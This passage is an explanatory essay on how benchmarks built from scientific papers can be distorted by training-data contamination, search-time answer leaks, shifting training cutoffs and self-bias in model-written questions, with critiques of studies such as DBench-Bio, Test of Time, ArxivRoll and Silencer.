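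Yang and colleagues intended to use only abstracts published after a model's release, but GPT-5.2 (11 December), Gemini 3 Flash (18 December) and GLM-4.7 (23 December) came out during the test period. The overlap probably did little harm, because developers normally finish collecting training data well before a release. Preprints are a bigger worry, because Yang and colleagues dated each paper by its entry into PubMed, and biologists often post their results months before a journal publishes them.

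A new paper may also contain no new finding. One question is about how cancer cells evade the immune system, and its answer key lists impaired antigen presentation and the protein PD-L1. Both are textbook material, so a model can get credit for them without predicting anything.

Other questions may be impossible to answer by reasoning. One is how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. According to the answer key, it makes cells break down an enzyme called P4HA2, which sets off further changes. The model proposed several more familiar mechanisms, starting with the NRF2 pathway. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure to derive new knowledge, but a good biologist who hadn't seen the experiment's results might have given the same answer. The question also reveals that brusatol works, which is often the first thing a scientist would want to predict.

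Low scores on DBench-Bio show that models rarely reproduce the details of new findings, but they are much weaker evidence that the models reason badly.

### Why evidence of failure is more robust

Contamination is a smaller threat to a finding that models fail. The reason is simple:

measured score = score without exposure + gain from exposure

If the gain from exposure is positive, the score without exposure would be lower than the measured score. A high score may therefore be due mostly to the training data, but exposure can't account for a low one. If Cedar trained on the tomato paper and still can't explain why the fungus stops helping, that is better evidence of a gap in its knowledge than the same mistake from a model never exposed to the finding.

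Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about their own results in *SoundnessBench*, which tests whether models can recognise badly designed research before anyone carries it out. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reduce each one to a proposal with the hypothesis and planned experiments but not the results. They labelled 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, based on referees' scores for the full papers.

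Twelve models approved, on average, 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. The papers and reviews were public, so some models may have trained on them. Ho and colleagues reason that a model that had memorized a referee's criticism could have rejected the proposal more easily, so the true failure rate should be at least as high as the measured rate.

The argument holds for exposure to the reviews, but exposure to the papers could have the opposite effect. Authors present their work favourably, and a rejected paper may still be online with an abstract that describes the method as successful. A model that remembers only the abstract could be more likely to approve the proposal. Exposure would then lower the model's score, and the measured failure would be too large.

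Two checks suggest that neither effect was big. When the researchers removed method names and other identifying phrases, the share of unsound proposals that models approved rose by only about one percentage point. On papers from the 2026 conference, models whose training data should have ended earlier approved 77.5% of unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% for the whole benchmark.

In the second comparison, the two figures may come from different sets of models, because 73.9% matches the average for all twelve. The rate also varied without a clear trend, from 67% for 2022 papers to 80% for 2023 and 68% for 2025. A rise of a few points in 2026 could easily be unrelated to contamination.

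**Strictness is a separate problem.** A model can approve too many proposals because it can't tell good from bad, or simply because it sets a low bar. The researchers also told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong:

| Instructions | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

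Under the stricter instructions, the models approved far fewer proposals, but the difference between their approval rates for sound and unsound proposals hardly changed. That difference is the better measure of whether models can tell the two groups apart. It is small partly because the labels came from referees who had seen results that the models had not. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the standard instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

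The same reasoning applies to DBench-Bio. If some of its findings were in the training data, the models' low scores are even more striking. But the ranking could still be distorted if some models saw more of the findings than others.

### When the model can search the web

During the test, a model with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. Asked about tomatoes, Cedar might find the botanists' paper, the gardening magazine's story or the benchmark's answer key. Finding the paper would be a success if the team claims that Cedar can locate and use research, but finding the answer key would undermine any of the claims.

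Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study of agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps such as searching and opening pages. They tested agents on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. According to the paper's conference version, the agents found the questions with their answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, about 3% of the time. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site. Even if every find had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the overall score would have risen by only about 3 percentage points.

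Leaks can be much more common on older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. They used another model to check whether the pages it opened contained both the question and the correct answer. These figures combine their counts of leaked questions with the agent's scores:

| Benchmark | Questions with a leaked answer | Score without search | Score with search |
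|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 biology and chemistry questions) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaked answers clearly helped when the agent found them. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, it got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. That distortion is small compared with the 15 points it gained from searching. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points even though fewer than 1% of the answers leaked, so nearly all of that gain must have come from something other than leaks.

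The researchers' headline claim is that leaks inflated scores on questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This is hard to accept as a measure of leaked answers, because the agent found only three, which could add at most 2 points. The 4% seems to be the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions whose search results included no suspicious web address (20.8%). The researchers counted any address containing common words such as "question" or "test" as suspicious, and questions that bring up such addresses may differ in difficulty from the rest.

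Frequent leaks don't always inflate scores much. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research opened a page that had both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

The closest case to a benchmark made from papers is a test of Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources such as PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they tested it on MedQA. When they gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks in most of them (78% according to the main text, 65% according to an appendix). Keeping an agent away from exam websites therefore gives little protection if it can search the collection that supplied the questions.

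The importance of such a leak again depends on the claim. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract, so an agent that finds it has only recovered material the test was meant to provide. But if a builder used the same questions to claim that the agent can predict research findings, finding the abstract would invalidate the test. Yang and colleagues dealt with this in DBench-Bio by limiting searches to papers from before the test period, although a date limit can't exclude an earlier report of the same finding.

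Memory can also inflate scores on tests meant to measure searching. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built from facts less than 90 days old. Every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older benchmark of the same kind, although people found the two about equally hard. Much of the BrowseComp score apparently came from models using the web to confirm answers they already knew. Recent facts may also appear on fewer pages, which could slow down an agent more than a person.

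## Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but they can usually find out when a paper appeared. If a model does worse on questions about papers from after its training cutoff than on questions about earlier papers, it may have benefited from training on those earlier papers. Researchers call this drop post-cutoff decay and often treat it as a sign of contamination.

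A drop in accuracy after the training cutoff is a much less reliable sign of contamination when a language model wrote the questions. In the most direct study, models' accuracy showed no overall decline after the cutoff on model-written questions about mathematics and physics papers. It fell slightly when the researchers instead copied abstracts from the same collection and blanked out some of the words. A benchmark can therefore show no drop after the cutoff even if its source papers were in the training data.

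### What the test assumes

Suppose the imaginary team adds questions about plant-science papers from 2025. Alder, whose training cutoff is December 2024, scores 70% on the questions about 2024 papers and 62% on the new ones. The team concludes that exposure to the 2024 papers raised Alder's score by 8 points.

That conclusion assumes that Alder's training data ends in December 2024, that nobody reported the 2025 findings before then, and that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

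If either of the first two assumptions is wrong, the team puts some questions in the wrong group, which shrinks the measured effect:

measured decay = gain from exposure × (1 − *u* − *v*)

Here *u* is the share of "before" questions whose findings were missing from the training data, and *v* is the share of "after" questions whose findings were in it. If exposure raises the score by 10 points, and *u* is 30% and *v* is 20%, the team measures a decay of only 5 points. Sorting mistakes like these make contamination harder to detect, but they cannot produce decay if exposure made no difference.

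A change in difficulty is more troublesome because it can hide decay or imitate it.

### Cutoffs that are off by months

Developers usually state a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge can become unreliable well before it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from how well models answer factual questions about different periods. It found that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, ended in September 2023. The paper gives OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024, ten months later. Asking the model does not help, since it gave its cutoff as September 2021.

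One likely reason a model's knowledge fades before its training cutoff is that people have had less time to write web pages about recent events. A date test that used July 2024 as the cutoff for this model would put ten months of mostly unfamiliar material in the "before" group.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff can also be a few months later than the stated one. Some developers, including Mistral, don't state a cutoff for some of their models.

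Different kinds of text can also have different cutoffs. Olmo 3's arXiv collection, for instance, stops well over a year before its web pages do. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define an effective cutoff as the date at which a model's knowledge of a given source seems to end. They estimated this date by testing models on successive versions of the same material, and found that it often differed drastically from the reported cutoff.

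Training also has several stages. Alder's developer might finish the main data set in December 2024 and then, in spring 2025, write the examples that turn the model into an assistant. If one of those examples explains a new result about root fungi, Alder can learn it after its official cutoff.

The model's release date is a safer boundary. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, most developers don't change a model's parameters after release without giving it a new version name. The boundary fails if a developer does update a model without a new name or date. It can also fail if the developer adds recent facts to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation.

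Using the release date as the cutoff means excluding some recent papers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested whether models could pick a paper's author from five candidates, given only the title and abstract. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To rule out memory, they used papers from 2024 and 2025 and models that they describe as trained before then. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, so by the release-date rule, papers from more than eight months of 2024 could have been in its training data.

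### Findings that came out early

A finding often becomes public before the paper's publication date. The tomato botanists might have described their result at a conference in summer 2023, posted the preprint in March 2024 and published the journal version in February 2025. If the team dates the paper by its journal publication, the paper counts as new to Alder, even though the preprint went online nine months before Alder's cutoff.

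Dating papers by a step later than their first public version can badly weaken the test in fields where preprints are common. If half the papers in the "after" group had preprints before the cutoff, and the model trained on all of those preprints, the test would detect only half the gain from exposure. BrainBench and DBench-Bio both dated papers this way.

Builders can reduce the problem by searching for earlier versions of a sample of papers. If they check 200 papers and find one earlier version that they had missed, the estimated rate is 0.5%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be almost 3%. Even 3% would barely change the measured decay. However, the search would probably miss conference talks, theses and preprints with a different title, so the rate of early findings could be higher than the rate of early papers.

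### Questions that become harder or easier

Scores can also fall after the cutoff because newer papers are harder. A paper from 2025 may use a method invented in 2024, and a model without that background would struggle even if it had never trained on any of the benchmark's papers.

A second model with an earlier cutoff can help to separate difficulty from exposure. Suppose Cedar's training data ended in December 2023, so that the 2024 and 2025 papers are equally new to it:

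| Model | Questions about 2024 papers | Questions about 2025 papers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (cutoff December 2024) | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Cedar (cutoff December 2023) | 50% | 47% | −3 points |

Cedar's 3-point drop can't come from exposure, so it suggests that the newer questions are harder. Subtracting it leaves 5 points that exposure to the 2024 papers might explain. This estimate is approximate because harder questions don't lower strong and weak models' scores by exactly the same amount.

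### 1,643 questions and no decay

RealMath, the benchmark whose builders used o3-mini to turn theorems into questions, showed no post-cutoff decay, although its papers were freely available online. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, investigated why. (The lead author of RealMath is a different Zhang.)

The starting pool was 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from their theorems, and GPT-4.1 removed trivial and duplicate ones. People then checked the remaining 1,690 questions and rejected 47, which left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. Each question had a single definite answer and was meant to require more than five steps of reasoning.

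Eight models from four developers answered the questions without web access, and o4-mini graded them. These are the changes in accuracy after each model's stated cutoff, in percentage points:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | −3.5 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
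| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | +4.1 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +3.1 | +5.9 |

On average, the models scored 2.19 points higher on questions from after the cutoff (95% confidence interval +0.61 to +3.78). The researchers also compared only questions from the two to five months on either side of each cutoff and again found no consistent drop in performance.

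The confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the 16 changes as independent, even though all eight models answered the same questions. Every model improved in physics, as would happen if the later physics questions were easier. The average gain was 3.6 points in physics and only 0.8 in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement puzzling and suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which lead to easier questions.

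Easier questions after the cutoff could have hidden some decay. A rise of 2 points could mean that exposure did nothing and the later questions were 2 points easier, or that exposure raised scores on the earlier questions by 3 points and the later questions were 5 points easier. Each developer had two models with different cutoffs, so the researchers could have used one model to correct for question difficulty in the other's results, but they reported each model's change separately.

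The test is also too small to detect a modest effect in any one model. If the questions are spread evenly over the months, a single model's change in one subject has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 8 points. The results are good evidence against a large, consistent decay, but they can't rule out a decay of a few points.

o4-mini may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test. In physics it scored highest of the eight models, with 36.8% before its cutoff and 40.5% after. In mathematics it was just behind o3-mini before the cutoff and first after it. These results are consistent with self-bias, but o4-mini was also one of the strongest reasoning models in the group, and the study has no questions from another writer for comparison. Self-bias would not affect the search for decay unless it changed over time, because the same model wrote and graded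 the questions on both sides of the cutoff.

### The same papers as cloze questions

To test whether the way o4-mini wrote the questions had removed the decay, Zhang and colleagues made cloze questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. A cloze question copies a passage and removes words for the model to fill in. The researchers had o4-mini choose five meaningful words or phrases to remove from each abstract.

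A cloze question from the tomato paper might read, "The warm plants passed less ___ to the fungus".

All three models tested on these questions did slightly worse after their cutoffs:

| Model | Model-written, mathematics | Model-written, physics | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.5 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

These drops are small enough that each could be due to chance. To produce the figures, o4-mini graded whether each answer matched the missing phrase. Two automatic measures of word overlap mostly gave even smaller drops, and one showed a slight rise for Llama 4 Scout.

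The decay was larger on cloze questions from RealMath's papers, which the researchers gave to three of the older models tested in that project:

| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |

Both word-overlap measures also fell for all three models. The evidence of decay on cloze questions is therefore fairly convincing for RealMath's papers but only suggestive for the newer set.

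The two kinds of question differ in source as well as style. The cloze questions came from abstracts, while the model-written ones came from theorems in the body of each paper. Many websites copy abstracts, so they probably appear more often in training data than the theorems do. A fairer comparison would draw both kinds of question from the theorems, or both from the abstracts.

### Rewriting questions that already showed decay

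Two further experiments avoid that problem, because they start with existing questions and change only the wording.

Zhang and colleagues took 400 problems dated May 2023 to March 2024 from LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which earlier work had found clear decay in performance after the training cutoff. They had o4-mini change each problem's setting, names and test values but keep the algorithm that solves it. In one of their examples, a task about finding two numbers in an array becomes one about finding two weights in a list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed clear decay on the rewritten problems.

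The second used multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. This time o4-mini reworded the question but left the answer options alone:

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |

Rewording reduced the average decay from 3.8 points to 0.9, but GPT-4o mini still lost 5 points. A model that has learned a simple fact can often give it however the question is phrased. The tomato question asks for such a fact, so rewording it might also leave much of the decay.

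### Tracing an answer to a training document

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a connection between the questions and particular training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much one training document affects a model's answer.

The idea is to ask what would happen if the document counted slightly more in training. Would the model's answer become more probable or less? Retraining the model to find out would be far too expensive, so the method estimates the effect from the finished model:

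influence ≈ **a** · (**G** + *λ***I**)⁻¹ **d**

Here **a** is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the answer more probable, and **d** is the direction in which training on the document would push them. If the two directions agree, the document has a high influence. The middle part corrects for the model being more sensitive to some parameter changes than others. **G** describes that sensitivity, **I** is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small number that keeps the calculation stable.

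The researchers needed a model with public training data, so they chose OLMo 2 7B. They selected 40 papers known to be in that data and made one cloze question and one model-written question from each. They then ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence on each answer.

| Where the source paper ranked | Cloze questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
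| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25.0% |

The source paper was the most influential document for 31 of the 40 cloze questions but only 7 of the 40 model-written ones. Part of this difference is expected, because a cloze question repeats most of an abstract and so closely matches the training document whether or not the model remembers the missing words.

Even 17.5% is far above the 0.01% expected from picking one of the 10,000 documents at random, so some of the model-written questions evidently still had a detectable connection to their papers. However, most of the other documents were probably unrelated to the subject, so few were likely to rank above the source paper. A review or a later paper that restated the theorem might have done so if it had been in the sample.

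The experiment does not measure how much exposure to the papers helped OLMo 2 answer the questions. The researchers did not report whether its answers were correct, and every paper was in the training data, so there were no questions from after the cutoff for comparison.

### Does rewriting prevent recall or hide it?

The same team has interpreted its results in two ways. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) argued in an earlier version of the study, *Beyond Memorization*, that the lack of decay showed resistance to contamination. In their view, remembering the paper helps little because the questions require several steps of reasoning. They recommended writing benchmark questions this way to protect against contamination.

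The 2026 version is more cautious and presents the same 1,643 questions mainly as evidence that the date test is fragile. Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim that "absence of performance decay means absence of contamination". On this reading, exposure may still raise the scores even if they show no visible drop at the cutoff.

The second position is safer because the questions may need less reasoning than the first position assumes. In one published example, the theorem gives an explicit formula for a bound, and o4-mini's question asks for that bound. A model that remembered the theorem could answer by stating the formula.

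A third possibility is that there was little contamination for the rewriting to remove or the date test to detect. Given the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues observed, exposure to one theorem in one paper may usually have very little effect.

Separate scores for questions from before and after the cutoff would help distinguish the first two interpretations. If rewriting prevents recall, scores on the older questions should fall to about the level of the newer ones. If rewriting hides contamination, scores on the older questions should stay high, and something else, such as easier wording, should raise scores on the newer ones. For the Wikipedia questions, the researchers published only the size of each change, which fits either pattern.

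For now, a date test is more useful when it shows a drop in scores after the cutoff than when it doesn't. If Alder did worse on cloze questions from 2025 abstracts than on those from 2024, and Cedar did not, the team would have good reason to suspect that Alder had trained on the 2024 papers. If Alder's scores on Birch's questions were the same before and after the cutoff, the team still could not claim that the papers were new to Alder.

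### ArxivRoll and the rugged score

Some benchmark builders try to avoid old questions by making new ones from recent papers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which is meant to produce a new test every six months from papers in eight fields. Its builders keep each test private until they have scored the models, then publish it and stop using it.

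A program cuts the questions directly from the papers, so no language model chooses the topics or writes the key. There are three types:

- **Sequencing:** the program shuffles the parts of a passage, and the model picks the right order from four options.
- **Cloze:** the program removes whole sentences, and the model picks the option that puts them back in the right places.
- **Prediction:** the program removes the last sentence of a passage, and the model chooses it from four sentences, the other three being similar ones from the same paper.

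Every correct answer reproduces the paper's own text, which largely avoids circularity but exposes the questions to source contamination. The 2024 test used papers from April to September of that year. Its builders gave it to models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could have trained on those papers.

Liang and colleagues compare each model's results on public and private tests with what they call a rugged score. For a pair of tests in the same field, it is:

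rugged score = 2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

They average this over all pairs and add a similar term for tests that have no partner. A model that scores 80% on a public test and 40% on the private one gets 2 × (80 − 40)/(80 + 40), or about 0.67. The builders take a high value as a sign that the public result overstates the model's ability, either because the test leaked or because the developer concentrated on that kind of task.

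A public exam and a sentence-ordering puzzle are different tasks. If a model with no exposure to either test scored 80% on the exam and 40% on the harder puzzle, its rugged score would also be 0.67. All 14 models in the published table have positive scores, from 0.48 to 1.41, as they would if the private tests were just harder.

The highest scores seem to reflect problems with the answer format. These are the results on the private computer science questions for four of the models:

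| Model | Sequencing | Cloze | Prediction | Rugged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 25.0% | 32.9% | 0.70 |
| Phi-3 mini | 6.3% | 21.9% | 11.9% | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.5% | 14.7% | 3.4% | 1.41 |

Random guessing would give about 25%. The larger Qwen model is unlikely to be ten times worse than the smaller one at choosing the next sentence. The builders limited each response to 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches, so a model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong even if it was able to pick the right sentence. The low private score then produces a high rugged score, which makes the model look contaminated.

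### What the 2026 results show

The 2026 test has 1,121 questions and covers newer models, but format still has a large effect on the ranking. The builders rank models by their accuracy on the questions to which they gave any response:

| Model | Questions with a response | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.9% | 70.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
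| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.7% | 53.3% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.7% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first although it responded to only about 90 questions. The builders flag it and other models with many missing responses, but keep them in the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to every question and got none right, though even random guessing would almost certainly have gotten some right. Among the models that responded to nearly every question, the top four are too close to rank.

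The cloze questions may be faulty. Across the eight fields combined, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered about 28% of them correctly, GPT-5.5 about 29%, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a far smaller and older model, about 30%. On the prediction questions, the two leading models scored between 60% and 84%, depending on the field. If the strongest models do no better than a very weak one on only one type of question, a likely cause is that some questions have wrong answer keys or several defensible answers.

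On the 2024 edition of the private tests, the models' rankings had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two responses is better. These correlations support using the tests to rank models that follow the format, but they don't show that the gap between scores on the private tests and a public exam measures contamination.

### Hidden citations in new papers

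*SCALAR* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) also uses new papers but takes the answer key from the papers' own citations. The model gets a machine-learning paper with a citation hidden and must pick the missing reference from four works on the paper's reference list. Human experts got more than 90% right. In a harder version with four hidden citations, no model got more than half right.

SCALAR tests reading more directly than ArxivRoll does because it gives the model the paper. A model could still answer from memory if it had trained on the paper, so SCALAR's developers checked for this using ICLR conference papers from 2022 to 2025. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the text leading up to a hidden citation and asked them to name the reference without answer options. They conclude that models had often memorised the papers from before 2023, while those from 2024 and 2025 were largely new to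 them.

The age of the cited works could produce the same pattern. Papers tend to cite recent research, so a 2025 paper cites more work published after GPT-4o's training cutoff. GPT-4o would fail to name those references even if it were equally familiar with every paper in the test. A better check would use only references cited by papers from all four years, such as a well-known language model from 2018, and test whether the models still named them more often in the older papers.

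## Designing and reporting a benchmark that limits both problems

Circularity is easier to limit than contamination. If several model families write the questions and every model answers all of them, the benchmark's builders can measure how much each family gains from answering its own questions and remove most of that advantage from the scores. To rule out contamination, they need models that never trained on the source material. Researchers have started to build such models, but they are far weaker than the leading ones, and some text from after the intended cutoff date still gets into their training data.

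### Every family writes and every family answers

In a crossed design, each family writes part of the benchmark and every model answers all of it. Suppose Alder and Birch each write 1,000 questions about the same plant-science papers:

| Model | Alder's questions | Birch's questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 82% | 70% | 76% |
| Birch | 76% | 74% | 75% |

Alder leads by 6 points on its own questions, trails by 4 on Birch's and leads by 1 on average. The interaction is how much the lead depends on who wrote the questions:

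interaction = (82 − 76) − (70 − 74) = 10 points

If both models gain equally from their own questions, each gains 5 points. Subtracting 5 points from each model's score on its own questions leaves Alder ahead by 1 point on both halves, the same as its average lead.

The equal split is only an assumption. If Alder gained all 10 points and Birch gained none, Alder's corrected score on its own questions would be 72%, and Birch would lead by 4 points on both halves. Finding the actual split requires questions from a third writer, Cedar. If Birch leads Alder by 1 point on Cedar's questions, then Alder gained about 7 points from its own questions and Birch about 3.

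A simpler remedy is to drop the questions each model wrote from its own score, but this can distort the comparison because the models are then scored on different questions. Alder would score 70% on Birch's questions and Birch 76% on Alder's, so Birch would seem to lead by 6 points. Much of that lead would exist because Alder's questions are easier. It is fairer to compare each pair of models on questions that neither of their families wrote.

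The translation tests by Xu and colleagues allow this comparison, which ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude Opus 4 third, even though each model had come first on its own test.

A crossed design needs many questions. With 1,000 questions from each writer, the interaction in the example has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so the builders could detect a 10-point gain but would probably miss a 3-point gain.

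It also cannot reveal an error or a clue that the families share. Suppose Alder and Birch make the same errors, which earn each of them 3 undeserved points on both halves. All four scores would be 3 points too high, but the leads and the interaction would not change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which uses the other models' rankings as a proxy for true quality.

### Silencer's four remedies

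Yuan and colleagues designed a method called Silencer to reduce the self-bias they had measured. It has four steps:

1. **Pooled topics.** Each question writer lists possible topics and other features for the questions. It then sees every writer's list and merges the best entries, so its own preferences count for less.
2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen writer rewords each question without changing its meaning.
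3. **Label calibration.** All the writers answer the question and give their reasons. The original writer compares these answers with its key and decides whether to change it.
4. **Weighted pooling.** The builders combine the writers' tests into one test of the usual size, taking more questions from some writers than from others.

Every writer starts with equal weight in the combined test, and the method calculates each model's score on it. The method then gives more weight to writers whose own tests produce results similar to the combined test's, and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

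These are the results in mathematics. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written MATH test:

| Method | Self-bias | Gain if the reference models average 70% | Correlation with MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1205 | 8.4 points | 0.79 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.1179 | 8.3 points | 0.79 |
| Cross-paraphrase only | 0.1074 | 7.5 points | 0.80 |
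| Label calibration only | 0.1109 | 7.8 points | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.1002 | 7.0 points | 0.84 |
| All three, then equal pooling | 0.0218 | 1.5 points | 0.92 |
| All three, then weighted pooling | 0.0140 | 1.0 point | 0.94 |

The three question-level remedies together removed only a sixth of the self-bias, and pooling then removed most of the rest. The first result seems odd because Yuan and colleagues named wrong answer keys as the main cause of the bias, and label calibration targets those keys directly.

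One explanation is that calibration corrected few keys. With o3-mini as the judge, the share of wrong keys fell only from 12.3% to 10.8%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys got slightly worse. The other models may have made many of the same mistakes.

Pooling works on every cause at once because it dilutes them. A model that wrote a seventh of the questions can have an author's advantage on only that seventh. The measured self-bias fell even faster than this, because the other writers were also gaining on their own questions, which raised the average that the model had to beat. If *T* writers contribute equally, and all of them are among the *K* reference models, dilution alone predicts roughly:

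self-bias after pooling = self-bias before pooling × (*K* − *T*) / [*T* × (*K* − 1)]

Yuan and colleagues had a pool of 16 reference models. With *K* at 16 and a starting self-bias of 0.1002, the prediction is very close to what they measured:

| Number of writers | Predicted self-bias | Measured self-bias, equal pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
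| 6 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Dilution therefore seems to explain nearly all the benefit of equal pooling, but it does not correct any wrong answer keys. If every reference model were also a writer, the formula would give a self-bias of zero no matter how many keys were wrong. A model outside the pool would still be at a disadvantage. For example, if seven writers each gain 7 points on their own questions, each gains 1 point on the combined test, while an outside model gains nothing.

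The higher correlation with MATH is better evidence that the combined test is more accurate, although Yuan and colleagues suspect that some of the models had trained on MATH.

Weighting each writer's test by its agreement with the others can favor a shared error. If four of five writers share a false belief about root fungi, the fifth writer's test may rank the models more accurately but will get less weight because its results differ. In the experiments with seven writers, those with high self-bias usually got low weights (a correlation of 0.95). With three writers, the correlation was only 0.45, and weighting barely reduced self-bias (from 0.031 to 0.030).

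The full method uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary question writing. A team working from papers might get most of the benefit with fewer tokens by having several model families write equal numbers of questions about the same papers.

### Keys that do not depend on a model's opinion

If all the writers share an error, the answer key should come from someone else. Experts are the obvious choice because their mistakes are less likely to match a particular model's.

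A benchmark's answer key can also come from measurements of nature. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects on gene regulation. A proposal counted as correct only if it exactly matched an answer recorded after the model's training cutoff. Exact matching keeps a grader's preferences out of the score, but it can be too strict, because a different formula with the same properties would be marked wrong.

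Their theory also explains why builders should count wrong proposals as well as hits. If the candidates that a model proposes have an average probability *γ* of being true, then:

expected discoveries per false proposal = *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

When *γ* is 20%, the model makes one discovery for every four false proposals. A benchmark that reports only discoveries would reward a model for making more proposals.

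**Executed code.** A forum post, *ai is bad at physics*, describes PRBench, in which a model must reproduce a physics paper's numerical results by writing a simulation. The papers don't fully explain the numerical methods or how to turn the physical conditions into code, so copying the text is not enough. The builders must still run the code and check that it calculates the result, because a model trained on the paper could print the published number.

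A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, regardless of which model wrote it. It does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and in some of the translated *Annals of Mathematics* papers the two did not match.

None of these keys prevents contamination if the answer is already in print. For the tomato benchmark, the team could ask a laboratory to run a new experiment and keep the result unpublished until the models had answered. That would address both circularity and contamination, but every few questions would require a growing season and greenhouse space.

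### Private and single-use questions

Keeping the questions private protects against item contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they were public. If the builders had kept the whole exam private, its incorrect answer keys might still be affecting every score.

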